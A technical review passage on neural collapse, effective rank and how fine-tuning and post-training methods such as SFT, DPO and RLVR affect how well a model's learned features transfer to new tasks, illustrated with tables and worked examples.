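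Rofin and colleagues also tested the effect of the learning rate by fine-tuning four language models of about a billion parameters and comparing versions that had reached the same training loss. Higher rates led to lower scores on general tasks and turned the main directions of the features further from their pretrained positions. A new head could undo a pure rotation, so these angles alone do not show that the features became less useful.

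Changes to pretraining can reduce this fragility. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low even after a small harmful change. Fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss of a 60-million-parameter model pretrained this way by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally pretrained model that learned the code equally well. Raising the peak learning rate during pretraining and shortening the final period in which it is lowered also helped, though this sometimes made the base model slightly worse.

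In these experiments, fine-tuning lasted at most one pass through the data and used no weight decay, so neural collapse is an unlikely cause of the damage. The results are good evidence that pretraining affects forgetting. But Watts and colleagues measured the complete model's loss and did not train new heads, so the results do not show how much information the features lost.

### Features that pretraining never learned

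A fine-tuned model may also transfer poorly because the pretrained features lacked something the new task needs. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that this can happen even when the pretraining data includes the new task. In their two-feature example, positive points lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative points at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest of the four points. It can classify the other three correctly using just one feature, so a network biased towards using few features need not learn the other.

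Suppose the network learns only the first feature. A later task might require separating the negative point (0, 1) from the two positive points. The first feature is 0 for the negative point and 1 and −1 for the positive points, so no single threshold separates them. The second feature would have made the task easy. A new head trained on this network would fail even though fine-tuning had not destroyed any features.

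Yang and colleagues support the argument with results from earlier studies. In two image experiments, networks pretrained on data with a misleading shortcut reached 94% and 81% after their heads were refitted on balanced data, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained directly on balanced data. Joining the features of four image networks trained from different random starts improved transfer accuracy by 9% over a single network of the same total size, which suggests that each network lacked some features that the others had learned.

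The evidence from genomics is less clear. A carefully designed system trained directly on each task averaged 0.761, above the best pretrained model's 0.725, but two simpler networks trained the same way scored below 0.70. So the architecture may explain some of the first system's advantage.

The argument also depends on fine-tuning staying close enough to the pretrained weights to act like a linear probe on a fixed set of features. Boursier and Flammarion prove that fine-tuning can learn a missing feature, given enough examples and a suitable training method. A missing feature is therefore most likely to remain missing when the new dataset is small or the weights barely move. Probing the features both before and after fine-tuning helps distinguish a feature that was missing from the pretrained model from one lost through collapse.

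## Does neural collapse make features transfer better or worse?

Neural collapse can make features transfer better or worse, depending on which variation it removes. A new head needs fewer examples if collapse removes random noise around each class, but if it removes differences that a later task needs, no new head can recover them. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions partly because they measured collapse on different data. Some used source data from pretraining, while others used downstream data from the new task. They also differed in whether they measured training or held-out examples. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

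### Two ways to look collapsed

Suppose a network learns to tell animals from vehicles, using equal numbers of pictures of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. It has two features. The first averages +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. The second averages +s for cats and cars and −s for dogs and trucks, so it distinguishes the two kinds of picture within each group. Both features vary randomly around these averages, with variance ε.

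The table below uses CDNV, the average variance of two classes divided by the squared distance between their means, so a lower value means more collapse. The CDNV between animals and vehicles is (s² + 2ε)/4, because the difference between cats and dogs counts as variation within the animal class. The CDNV between cats and dogs is ε/(2s²). The last column shows the best linear head's accuracy at telling cats from dogs, assuming normally distributed noise.

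| Change | s | ε | CDNV, animals and vehicles | CDNV, cats and dogs | Accuracy, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 97.7% |
| Less noise | 1 | 0.04 | 0.270 | 0.020 | Over 99.9% |
| Smaller difference between cats and dogs | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.128 | 12.5 | 57.9% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.023 | 2.0 | 69.1% |

Every change lowers the CDNV for the source classes, animals and vehicles, but only reducing the noise by itself makes it easier to tell cats from dogs. The network in the last row looks by far the most collapsed on its source classes, yet a head trained on its features confuses cats and dogs almost a third of the time.

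### The argument that collapse helps

*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* gives the main theoretical argument that collapse helps transfer. In its setup, a developer trains a network on l source classes, freezes the features, and then trains a new head on a few labelled examples of unseen classes. The proof starts with collapse on the training images, extends it to new images of the same classes and then to new classes, and finally relates it to the error of the new head.

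For two source classes, let V̂ be the CDNV on the training images and V the CDNV over all images of those classes. With high probability,

V ≤ (V̂ + B)(1 + A)².

A and B depend on how far the averages over the training images differ from the true averages, relative to the distance between the class means. Both typically shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training images per class. A network that has collapsed on enough training images should therefore also cluster new images tightly by class.

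To reach new classes, the paper treats classes the way statisticians usually treat examples, as random draws from a larger pool. The expected CDNV of two new classes is then at most the average over the source classes, plus terms of roughly the size

p / (√l · Δ²),

where p is the number of features. Δ is the smallest distance between the means of any two classes in the pool, under any feature map that training might produce. The extra terms shrink as the number of source classes grows.

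The last step turns a low CDNV into a low error. Suppose the new task has k equally common classes with n labelled examples each, and the head assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. Its expected error is at most

16(k − 1) · V · (1 + 1/n),

where V is now the CDNV of the new classes. With five classes and five examples of each, this comes to 76.8V. Random guessing has an error of 80%, so the bound guarantees something better only if V is below about 0.01. The requirement is less strict if each class spreads equally in all directions, because 1/p then replaces the 1 in the last bracket. With 512 features, a V below about 0.06 is enough.

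The assumption about Δ matters most. Δ covers the new classes as well as the source classes, so the proof assumes that the network keeps classes apart even when it hasn't seen them. If the network maps two new classes to the same point, the bound becomes useless. The paper acknowledges that nothing guarantees a large Δ, but argues that it is usually large enough when there are many features and the feature maps resemble random ones. The proof also assumes that the new classes come from the same pool as the source classes. This is reasonable for a network that learns 60 kinds of object and then must classify five more, but it does not fit the network above, which learned "animal" and "vehicle" and must then distinguish cats from dogs.

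The paper's experiments support the theory under these conditions. The researchers trained image networks on between 5 and 60 source classes from four datasets and tested the frozen features on new classes from the same datasets. During training, CDNV fell on the training images, on held-out images of the same classes and on the new classes, but it usually stayed much higher on the new classes. Networks trained on more source classes had a lower CDNV on the new classes and needed fewer examples to learn them.

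However, these networks tended to have a higher CDNV on their source classes, because a task with more classes is harder to fit. When the researchers varied the number of classes, the networks that transferred better therefore tended to collapse less on the source data. This is consistent with the theorem, whose extra terms shrink as l grows, but it means the researchers could not have identified the best network from source collapse alone.

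Longer training did not help either. In the paper's comparison with other few-shot methods, the researchers tested both networks from the last ten of 100 epochs (passes through the data) and the network from the first 60 epochs that did best on held-out source images. The earlier networks transferred better in all six tests, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting to the source data and classes late in training.

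### Collapse on training data and on new data

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that collapse is mainly a product of optimisation and has little to do with generalisation. They distinguish three forms of it:

- In train collapse, all the training images of a class converge to one point as training continues.
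- In weak test collapse, every new image lands on one of k points, where k is the number of classes, though not necessarily the right one.
- In strong test collapse, every new image lands on the point for its most likely class.

Their definitions require collapse for a training set of any size. Strong test collapse is then practically impossible, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify every new image as well as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but they did not observe it when they trained several kinds of image network on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The spread within classes usually became very small on the training images but remained substantial on the test images in every case.

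This result contradicts the 2021 experiments less than it seems to. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* counts a falling CDNV as evidence that collapse carries over to new images, and in its theory the number of training images can grow. For Hui and colleagues, collapse on new images requires the spread to approach zero with a fixed number of training images. The spread on new images can fall a long way and then level off well above zero, which would be consistent with both results.

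Collapse on training images and collapse on test images can also change in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the final spread grew on training images but shrank on test images. The networks trained on more data also classified new images better, so ranking the networks by their collapse on training images would have put them in the wrong order. The training spread may have differed partly because training stopped after a finite time, since the researchers expect it to reach zero eventually for every size of dataset.

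Collapse on the training images is neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy on new images of the same classes. Networks that see each training image at most once do not collapse, but they can be as accurate on new images as networks trained until they fit every training image. One can also construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training images but classifies new ones at random.

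### The 20% limit

Full test collapse would prevent good accuracy on some new tasks. Hui and colleagues consider a network that learns to sort ten classes of image into two broad groups, such as animals and objects. If it collapses completely on new images, each image gets one of only two feature vectors. A new head trained to distinguish the ten classes must give the same answer for all images with the same vector, so it can predict at most two classes. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy cannot exceed 20%, however many labelled examples it has.

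The sentiment encoder has the same weakness, since it also learns only two classes. If it collapsed completely on new text, every sentence would get one of two vectors. A topic head could then predict at most two topics, and if topic were unrelated to sentiment, it would do no better than always predicting the most common one. But the real networks in these experiments did not collapse completely, and whether partial collapse does the same kind of harm has to be settled by experiment.

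Hui and colleagues tested this with two small experiments. In the first, a network with three hidden layers learned to tell odd from even digits, using 1,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the second, a ResNet18, a standard image network, learned to tell four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal, using 20,000 images from CIFAR-10. They saved each network at several points during pretraining, then gave every saved version a new head and fine-tuned the whole network on a more detailed task. The MNIST networks learned to recognise the ten individual digits from 500 new images, and the CIFAR-10 networks learned to recognise the eight individual kinds of vehicle and animal from 10,000 new images.

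In both experiments, the versions that had collapsed more on their pretraining images did worse on the finer task. This doesn't show that collapse caused the worse transfer, because the more collapsed versions had also trained for longer, and long training changes a network in other ways, such as the size of its weights and the curvature of its loss. The digit experiment used only 100 test images, and the researchers reported the best test accuracy over a range of learning rates.

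The researchers fine-tuned all the weights, so their experiments measured how good a starting point each version was, not how much information its frozen features held. Linear probing gave much lower accuracy, and they left out those results, which would have tested the 20% argument more directly.

### Collapse on source data and on downstream data

Li and colleagues partly reconcile the two positions by measuring NC1, the within-class spread relative to the distances between classes, on both kinds of data. They pretrained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-100 and varied either the image distortions used in training or the strength of adversarial training, which uses images designed to mislead the network. They then froze each network and trained new linear heads for four other datasets.

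Networks with a lower NC1 on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on all four datasets, including CIFAR-10 itself. The researchers found a similar pattern across public networks pretrained on ImageNet and across layers within a single network. In one ResNet34 and one vision transformer, heads were more accurate when trained on layers whose outputs were more collapsed on CIFAR-10, regardless of the layers' depth.

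Part of this relationship is nearly automatic, because a linear head can easily classify frozen features that already separate the new classes. NC1 also requires the new task's labels, so it is more like a probe than a label-free measure such as effective rank. Li and colleagues argue that NC1 is still more informative than a trained head's training accuracy. With CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, NC1 on the training images tracked test accuracy across datasets, but the head's training accuracy did not.

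They also note that NC1 measured on a downstream dataset was less closely related to accuracy on that dataset than NC1 measured on CIFAR-10 was. The CIFAR-10 value may therefore reflect how good a network's features are in general more than how well they suit a particular new task.

On the source data, the relationship was reversed. Networks that were less collapsed on CIFAR-100 did better on CIFAR-10, but only until NC1 reached about 1.0. In another set of experiments, the benefit continued beyond 2.0. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher NC1 can mean either that a network keeps more variety within each class or that it separates the classes poorly. A network with random weights has a very high NC1 and transfers badly. Since the turning point differs between set-ups, a developer cannot use a fixed NC1 value on source data to decide when to stop training.

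The network at the start of this section shows how both findings can hold. Shrinking the difference between cats and dogs lowers the source measure and raises the downstream one, while reducing noise lowers both.

### The most collapsed model is not always the best

Li and colleagues go further and conjecture that transfer is best when fine-tuning collapses the last-layer features as much as possible on the downstream training data, but their own results include a clear exception. They compared a linear probe with three kinds of fine-tuning: training one intermediate layer and the head, doing the same with an added connection from that layer directly to the head, and training the whole network. The two partial methods updated about 7% of the weights of a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet.

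In the table, the first number is test accuracy and the second is NC1 on the downstream training images after fine-tuning. The aircraft, texture and pet datasets are FGVC-Aircraft, DTD and Oxford-IIIT Pet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | Textures | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 85.41% / 1.81 | 65.38% / 18.40 | 44.83% / 19.84 | 68.87% / 3.54 | 90.89% / 1.49 |
| One layer | 94.60% / 0.29 | 79.13% / 3.44 | 71.98% / 2.71 | 72.62% / 1.14 | 91.95% / 0.56 |
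| One layer with added connection | 95.08% / 0.19 | 79.04% / 2.40 | 72.57% / 1.23 | 73.51% / 0.65 | 92.07% / 0.39 |
| Whole network | 95.25% / 0.04 | 79.57% / 0.06 | 83.52% / 0.25 | 75.20% / 0.25 | 86.25% / 0.12 |

Fine-tuning the whole network produced the most collapse on every dataset. It also gave the highest accuracy on four of them, but on the pet images it scored 5.8 points below the best partial method and 4.6 points below a linear probe on frozen features. With a vision transformer, full fine-tuning again produced the most collapse on all three datasets tested, but it gave the highest accuracy on only one and fell short by less than half a point on the other two.

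Overfitting is a likely explanation for the pet result. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so the pretrained features already suited the task and a linear probe scored over 90%. Full fine-tuning could improve little on that and could still fit accidental details of a small training set. The linear probe scored only 44.83% on the aircraft images, so the network had much more to learn and full fine-tuning helped a great deal.

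The exception also shows that NC1 means something different once a network has trained on the labels used to compute it. A low value may then show only that the network has fitted its training images. Hui and colleagues found this kind of collapse, train collapse, to be a poor guide to new data. Measuring NC1 on held-out pet images would help to show whether the collapse extends beyond the training set.

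All the accuracies in the table are in-distribution, so they do not show whether the fine-tuned features still serve other tasks.

### A collapsed layer and a less collapsed one

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025, *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*) tested features on tasks that the network never trained on. They built networks that limit collapse in one part and encourage it in another. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, is trained with an extra penalty that pushes the feature vectors of different images apart. Its output passes through a projector, two layers whose weights are fixed in the symmetrical arrangement typical of neural collapse, and then to the head.

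The researchers trained these networks from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes. They then froze the networks and trained new classifiers on the encoder's output and on the projector's output for eight other datasets, including ones of birds, flowers and aircraft. The table shows NC1 for the ImageNet classes and the average error on the eight datasets.

| Network | Projector NC1 | Projector error | Encoder NC1 | Encoder error |
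|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.393 | 66.36% | 2.175 | 41.85% |
| ResNet18 | 0.341 | 63.08% | 1.762 | 47.72% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.748 | 63.53% | 5.769 | 52.63% |

The less collapsed features, from the encoder, transferred better in all three networks, by 11 to 25 percentage points. But in the VGG17, the collapsed features, from the projector, gave a lower error on new images of the original classes (12.62% against 15.52%). They were also better for detecting unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the network misclassified 65% of unfamiliar images as familiar when it used the projector's features, compared with 88% with the encoder's.

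The comparison does not isolate the effect of collapse, because the projector also comes later in the network and has fixed weights. Later layers are usually more specialised whether or not they collapse. Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer of a small MNIST network collapsed first and most, so collapse tends to increase with depth.

Comparing encoders with each other avoids some of this problem. Harun and colleagues trained several versions of the VGG17, most of which differ from the main version in only one way. The table lists them in order of NC1.

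| Version of VGG17 | Encoder NC1 | Encoder error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without these additions | 0.766 | 49.54% |
| No penalty to spread features | 1.308 | 44.56% |
| Different normalisation of activations | 1.401 | 51.96% |
| One-layer projector | 1.673 | 45.37% |
| Main version | 2.175 | 41.85% |
| Squared-error loss | 2.267 | 59.56% |
| Wider projector | 2.341 | 43.33% |
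| Stronger penalty to spread features | 2.861 | 42.62% |
| Fixed head | 3.794 | 57.42% |
| Trainable projector | 13.953 | 39.38% |

The errors do not fall steadily down the table, so less source collapse is not enough for good transfer. The version with a fixed head was less collapsed than the main version, but its error was 57.42%, about 16 points higher. The version trained with squared error was about as collapsed as the main one, but its error was almost 18 points higher. Changing how the network normalises its activations raised the error by 10 points. That version did 7 points worse than the one without the spreading penalty, although it was slightly less collapsed.

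Across all ten versions, the rank correlation between NC1 and transfer error is −0.30. Without the fixed-head and squared-error versions, it is −0.81. Source collapse may therefore predict transfer error well among networks trained in similar ways, but poorly when the loss or the head differs. Eight or ten networks are too few to confirm this, particularly since the stronger correlation depends on leaving out the two worst exceptions.

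The encoder with the lowest transfer error also shows that avoiding collapse can reduce accuracy on the original classes. This encoder, from the version with a trainable projector, had an NC1 of nearly 14 and an error of 39.38% on the other datasets. On its original classes, its error was 23.64%, compared with 15.52% for the main version.

### Collapse along the directions that matter

CDNV can look high because of variation that has no effect on the task. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, use a measure that leaves it out. For classes i and j with means μᵢ and μⱼ, let u be the direction from one mean to the other, scaled to length 1, and let Σᵢ be the covariance of the features in class i. The directional CDNV is

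Ṽᵢⱼ = uᵀΣᵢu / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖².

The numerator is the variance of class i along the line between the two means. Variation at right angles to this line doesn't count, because it does not bring an example closer to the wrong mean.

This measure gives an upper bound on the error rate of a head that assigns each example to the nearer of two known means. If the means are a distance d apart, the head misclassifies an example of class i only if the example lies more than d/2 from its own mean in the direction of the other. The variance in that direction is Ṽᵢⱼd², so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of this is at most Ṽᵢⱼd²/(d/2)², or 4Ṽᵢⱼ. Luthra and colleagues show that the factor of 4 cannot be lowered without knowing more about the features than their variance.

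In the example with s = 1 and ε = 0.04, the ordinary CDNV for animals and vehicles is 0.27, and the 2021 bound gives an error of at most 432%, which is uninformative. The directional CDNV is 0.04/4 = 0.01, which gives an error of at most 4%. The difference between cats and dogs raises only the ordinary CDNV. The features have nearly collapsed along the line that separates animals from vehicles, but they still distinguish cats from dogs almost perfectly.

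Total variation still matters when labelled examples are scarce, because the head estimates the class means from them and variation in any direction makes the estimates less accurate. The full bound adds terms for this estimation error, which shrink as the number of examples grows. In the same example, the bound on classification error is about 56% with 10 labelled examples per class, which is worse than guessing, and about 8% with 100.

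Luthra and colleagues tracked both measures while training networks with four self-supervised methods. The directional CDNV fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13. The ordinary CDNV fell only modestly, and for some methods it rose for a time. They separately tested published pretrained networks on distinguishing pairs of ImageNet classes. Their bound followed the measured error fairly closely. With moderate numbers of examples, it fell below the 50% error expected from guessing, which an earlier bound based on directional CDNV did not.

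They also prove that one set of features can support many tasks in this way. The result covers two independent ways of labelling the same images, each with two equally common classes the same distance apart. If the directional CDNV is at most Ṽ for both, the cosine between the two separating directions is at most √(4Ṽ). With Ṽ = 0.01 this is 0.2, so the directions are close to perpendicular. If they were more closely aligned, differences in the second label would spread the examples out along the direction that separates the first label's classes. In an experiment with computer-generated images, the separating directions for colour, background, shape and size started out partly aligned and became nearly perpendicular during self-supervised training.

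Features can therefore collapse strongly for one task and still work well for others, provided the collapse occurs only along the direction that the first task uses. But developers cannot use the measure to anticipate problems with unknown future tasks. A low directional CDNV for sentiment shows that a sentiment head will work well, but a researcher must measure it again with topic labels to learn anything about topic. The experiments also covered only self-supervised pretraining, which uses no class labels and so, unlike supervised fine-tuning, does not directly push the network to remove variation within classes.

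### Which new classes stay apart

A classifier's training classes affect which new classes its features can separate. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a two-layer network after one step of gradient descent. Its results hold when the number of examples, the input size and the network width all grow together.

For two equally common training classes, the step adds a component to the features that depends on an input x only through the product β·x. The vector β is half the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. A new class with average input μ behaves according to β·μ:

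- If β·μ is large, whether positive or negative, the features of the class form a tight cluster.
- If β·μ is large for two new classes but has opposite signs, the network maps them far apart.
- If β·μ is large for both and has the same sign, the network maps them close together.
- If an input is perpendicular to β, training adds nothing useful to its features, and any differences come from the random starting weights.

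Suppose the two numbers in the animal and vehicle example are the network's inputs. Then β = (1, 0), and β·μ is +1 for both cats and dogs and −1 for cars. Training moves cats away from cars but adds the same component to the features of cats and dogs. Features can therefore form a tight cluster for each new class and still transfer poorly, because two clusters may lie on top of each other. The 2021 bound can fail for the same reason, since it requires the new classes to stay a minimum distance apart.

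To test these ideas on ordinary image networks, Yoo and colleagues trained ResNets on cars, birds, household products or clothing. They then checked how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, using only classes absent from training. In 29 of 32 comparisons, networks did best on new classes from the domain they had trained on. Adding more classes from the same domain helped, but adding all of ImageNet was not clearly better than adding only the ImageNet classes related to that domain.

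They also looked for new classes that a network had assigned to the same training class. Removing such duplicates from the test raised the score by 2.31 points more on average than removing the same number of classes at random, and it beat random removal in about 83% of cases. The effect ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of almost 13. The average gain agrees with the prediction that new classes interfere with each other when they resemble the same training class, although the theory covers a far simpler network.

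### The missing experiment

These studies provide little evidence about what happens when developers fine-tune a large pretrained model. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* and Luthra and colleagues tested frozen features after pretraining, and Harun and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Hui and colleagues did fine-tune, but they used small networks and measured collapse before fine-tuning. Yoo and colleagues came close to this situation when they started some of their networks from ImageNet weights, trained them on one domain and tested them on others, but they did not track NC1.

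Li and colleagues measured NC1 after fine-tuning, in networks with about 23 million and 88 million parameters. They found that fine-tuning can collapse features strongly, but does not always do so. On the aircraft images, full fine-tuning lowered NC1 from 19.84 to 0.25 in the ResNet50 and from 17.90 to 3.33 in the vision transformer. They did not test the fine-tuned features on any other task, so it is unclear whether the ResNet50's features, which had the larger drop in NC1, also lost more of their usefulness for other tasks.

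In theory, the sentiment encoder is at high risk because it trains on only two classes. Its main protection is that fine-tuning often stops before collapse is complete. To measure how much stopping early helps, researchers could save the encoder at regular intervals, continuing well after it labels every training review correctly. For each saved version, they would compute NC1 on training and held-out reviews and repeat the topic and grammar probes. They would also need runs of equal length that collapse to different degrees, to separate the effect of collapse from that of longer training.

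## Do language models lose dimensions when they are post-trained?

Post-training does not always reduce the number of directions a language model's features use. In a study that followed one model through three stages, effective rank rose during the first two and fell during the third. Another study reports a fall at every stage, but it used smaller models and measured them differently. The first study also contradicts the rule that lower rank means worse generalisation, because it links rising rank to weaker robustness, and the stage that lowered rank improved the model's answers to mathematics problems.

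### Rank during pretraining

The first study, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, began with two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, saved at many points in pretraining. The researchers ran 15,000 web texts through the models, took the last-layer features of each text's last token, and computed effective rank from the eigenvalues. The pretraining loss fell almost steadily, but the rank went through three phases:

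- Warm-up: while the learning rate was still rising, the rank dropped quickly. Models from this phase produced repetitive text.
- Expansion: the rank then grew two- to threefold, while the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the pretraining data.
- Compression: the rank fell again as variance concentrated in the strongest directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came in this phase.

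Rank therefore fell both early in training, when the models were repetitive, and late in training, when they were more capable. Within each of six models, the correlation between rank and accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was between −0.62 and −0.89. Each correlation was calculated across versions of one model from different points in training, so anything else that changed over the same period could explain it.

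The researchers also tested which directions the models' accuracy depended on. Removing the ten strongest directions from OLMo-2-7B's features lowered its SciQ accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. The weaker directions therefore held most of the information needed for the answers, although each adds little to the effective rank. A fall in effective rank can mean that these weak directions shrank, or only that the strong ones grew and left the weak ones intact.

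### Rank during post-training

The same study then followed Llama-3.1-8B through Tülu 3.1, an open post-training recipe with three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y₊) and one rejected (y₋). It minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π₀(y₋) ] ),

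where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets the scale. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a mathematics problem.

Effective rank rose steadily through SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. The paper plots these changes but does not state their size. It suggests that DPO raises rank because its loss has the same form as the loss used in contrastive learning, which trains a network to separate matching from non-matching examples and tends to increase rank in image models.

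The paper argues that SFT made the model less robust, the opposite of what we would expect if a lower rank meant worse generalisation. But its evidence comes from a different model, OLMo-2-1B. The researchers took versions of this model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 161,000 conversations. With longer pretraining, the loss fell on held-out conversations from the same set, but levelled off or rose slightly on AlpacaFarm, a separate set.

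They also fine-tuned a second copy of each version on AlpacaFarm itself, and a language model judged which copy replied better to a related set of prompts. As pretraining grew longer, the Anthropic-HH copy's win rate fell from 14% to 9%, while the base models' effective rank rose.

This experiment varied the length of pretraining, not the rise in rank during SFT. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage, which could by itself explain the result. The study therefore shows that higher rank can accompany weaker robustness, but not that one causes the other.

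### More correct answers, fewer kinds of answer

For RLVR, the researchers used AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, and a measure called pass@k. This is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. From N samples, of which c are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The researchers drew 512 samples per problem. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than its DPO starting point at pass@16 but lower at pass@256.

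An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. RLVR raises the chance to 50% on the first problem, where the model has found a method that works, and lowers it to 0.05% on the second, which needs a different method.

| Model | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | Mean pass@16 | Mean pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 2% | 2% | 27.6% | 99.4% |
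| After RLVR | 50% | 0.05% | 50.4% | 56.0% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but it has almost stopped producing the method that the second problem needs. Researchers disagree about how widely this narrowing occurs. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes some work in which RLVR only made solutions the model could already produce more likely, but other work in which longer training led to new solutions.

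Pass@256 depends on the probabilities that the model's own head assigns to answers, so a drop in it also does not show that the features lost information. The study did not train new heads to test for such a loss, and the paper describes its findings as primarily correlational.

Two other studies found that post-training lowered rank without a matching drop in another measure. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) compared three Qwen models before and after post-training. Each model read tokens generated by a hidden process it had never seen, and the study used probes to recover from the model's features what it had inferred about the process's state. Post-training lowered the effective rank in the later half of the network by 12% to 19%, but the probes' best R² changed by at most 0.05. *SLPO* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that reason in internal vectors instead of words.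 The effective rank of these vectors fell in every combination of model, dataset and training method, yet successive vectors became more distinct.

Language models can also gain dimensions when they are post-trained. Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026) note in *ShiftRAG* that contrastive training can counteract low rank when developers turn a language model into a text encoder, but that it severely degrades the model's ability to write text.

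### Rotation without a loss of rank

Some studies of post-training measure changes in the weights instead of the features. A weight matrix W stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values are those amounts, and its principal directions are the ones it stretches most. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured two kinds of change:

- Rotation: the angles between the principal directions before and after training.
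- Spectral drift: ‖s₁ − s₀‖ / ‖s₀‖, where s₀ and s₁ are the lists of singular values before and after training.

One study compared SFT with RLVR in several Qwen models. In one comparison, both methods started from the same 14-billion-parameter base model and reached similar mathematics performance. RLVR rotated the principal directions only slightly and left the singular values almost unchanged, while SFT caused much more rotation and drift. Two public models trained with preference methods, DPO and its variant SimPO, resembled the RLVR models.

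RLVR also appeared to leave many individual weights untouched. Between 36% and 92% of the stored weights did not change, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. Much of this difference came from the low-precision number format, which rounds small changes away. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of this apparent sparsity disappeared.

*GRRR* (2026) disagrees about the singular values. Across 29 training transitions, it found that SFT and reinforcement learning both preserved them with high precision, even when the resulting models behaved differently. It agrees that training redistributes weight among directions. A standard bound, which Zhu and colleagues use, shows why rotation and drift can come apart. If training changes W by ΔW, no singular value can change by more than ‖ΔW‖, the largest amount by which ΔW stretches any vector. The sine of the largest rotation angle is at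 most

‖ΔW‖ / γ,

where γ is the gap between the weakest principal singular value and the next one down. When the gap is small, a small update can turn the principal directions a long way and hardly affect the singular values.

Rank and rotation are therefore different properties. Suppose a matrix has singular values 3 and 1. Rotating its output by 90 degrees moves the strongest output direction as far as possible but leaves both singular values unchanged, so the effective rank computed from them also stays the same. Shrinking the second singular value to 0.01 without rotating anything lowers the effective rank from 1.75 to 1.02.

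The rank of the features can change even when the singular values of every weight matrix stay the same, because features also depend on how successive layers align. Suppose two layers each multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1. Together they multiply the coordinates by 9 and 1, so for inputs that vary equally in both directions, the features have an effective rank of 1.07. If training changes the first layer so that it also rotates its output by 90 degrees, the second layer stretches the direction that the first left unchanged. Both directions then grow by a factor of 3, and the effective rank rises to 2, although each layer's singular values are still 3 and 1. Feature rank can therefore rise during SFT while the singular values of the weights stay nearly constant.

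### How far SFT and DPO move a behaviour

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied whether a behaviour still uses the same features after further training, which the weights do not show directly. They looked at repeating text and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. For each behaviour, they selected the internal units whose activity best predicted it and found the main directions in which that activity varied. These directions define a subspace, which they compared before and after training Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of the behaviour.

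The table gives the range over the four settings. "Separation retained" is how well the original subspace still distinguishes examples with the behaviour from those without it, relative to the trained model's own subspace.

| Training | Mean angle from the original subspace | Separation retained |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4° to 10° | 1.00 to 1.10 |
| SFT | 22° to 28° | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| SFT, then DPO | 29° to 36° | 0.71 to 0.90 |

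SFT moved the subspaces much further than DPO did, and a later round of DPO did not move them back. The average squared cosine of the angles between the original and post-trained subspaces, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT. But even after SFT, the original subspace kept at least 81% of its power to identify the behaviour, so the large angles are not evidence of functional collapse.

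The comparison can't detect a change in rank either, because Wang and colleagues compared subspaces with the same number of dimensions. They describe their result as a contrast between SFT and reward optimisation, but the controlled runs used DPO, not RLVR.

In these studies, DPO resembles SFT in its effect on feature rank, which both raised in the Tülu model, but it resembles RLVR in its effect on rotation. The studies used different models and starting points, so this contrast needs to be tested on a single set of checkpoints. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all these measures track a single process of collapse.

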